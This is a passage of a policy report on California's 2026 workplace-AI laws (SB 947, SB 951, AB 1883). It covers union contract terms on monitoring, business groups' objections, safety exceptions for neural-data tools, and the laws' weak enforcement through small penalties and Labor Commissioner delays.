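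Fifty-one per cent of members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier reported relevant terms, compared with 23 per cent of those with contracts from 2022 and 36 per cent of those with contracts from 2024 and 2025. This is puzzling, because newer contracts should have more of these terms if unions were steadily catching up with technology. It is also puzzling that manufacturing and retail workers were among the least likely to report such terms, since an earlier survey had found above-average monitoring in both sectors.

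The survey did not measure whether members complained more. Contracts could plausibly make complaining safer, because many also require a good reason for discipline and let the union pursue a grievance for the worker. But a right to dispute decisions based on monitoring data, which seems the most relevant contract term, was not associated with a greater sense of influence over technology. About a quarter of members said they understood the tools but had no say over them.

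A union can waive SB 947 for its members if the contract does so explicitly and includes its own protection from algorithmic management. The contract's rules could suit the workplace better than the law does, or they could be weaker because the union traded protection for higher pay.

### Employers' objections and enforcement

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) criticized SB 947 for regulating low-risk uses of automated decisions. For a small employer, notices and reviews may well cost more than a simple attendance tool saves. SB 951 is easier to comply with because it only adds details to a layoff notice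 that employers with 75 or more staff must already send, as GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) shows.

Business groups had more specific objections to AB 1883. The Assembly's analysis lists four uses they wanted to keep: detecting unsafe driving, studying employees' gait to organise a warehouse better, spotting theft or intruders, and flagging bad behaviour towards customers. The final law no longer mentions gait, which meets the second objection. The third seems weaker, because cameras can usually detect a theft without guessing anyone's mood.

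The safety objection is the most serious. The Australian mine's anti-fatigue headbands, for example, collect neural data. AB 1883 states that it does not prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety", but the wording leaves it unclear whether a Californian mine could use such headbands with AI. The May version's safety exception explicitly excluded tools that used AI to draw inferences from neural data or emotions.

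Disclosure can also help people who cheat. If a platform tells a suspended courier exactly how it detected a shared account, other couriers can learn how to hide one. SB 947's right to a description of one's own data, but not of how the system works, is a reasonable compromise for fraud cases. It helps less when a worker suspects that a complaint lowered their score, because the description may not show how much weight the complaint had.

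Enforcement may be the biggest weakness of the California laws. AB 1883 originally let workers sue, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that legislators removed that right in a Senate committee. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) describes the same arrangement for surveillance in bathrooms, where the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor enforces the rules and the penalty is up to $500 per violation. An employer with a one-in-twenty chance of being caught would expect to pay at most $25 in penalties per violation, although punitive damages and legal fees could add far more.

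According to the Assembly's analysis of AB 1883, enforcing the May version could cost the Labor Commissioner millions of dollars, and most of the conduct it regulated was outside the office's usual work on wages and hours. The state's Department of Justice expected no significant extra work from the bill, which suggests that it did not plan to bring many cases. In 2024 the California State Auditor found that the Labor Commissioner's office was already typically taking more than two years to decide wage claims that the law required it to decide within 135 days. A worker who loses next month's shifts after reporting the trailers could face a similar wait.
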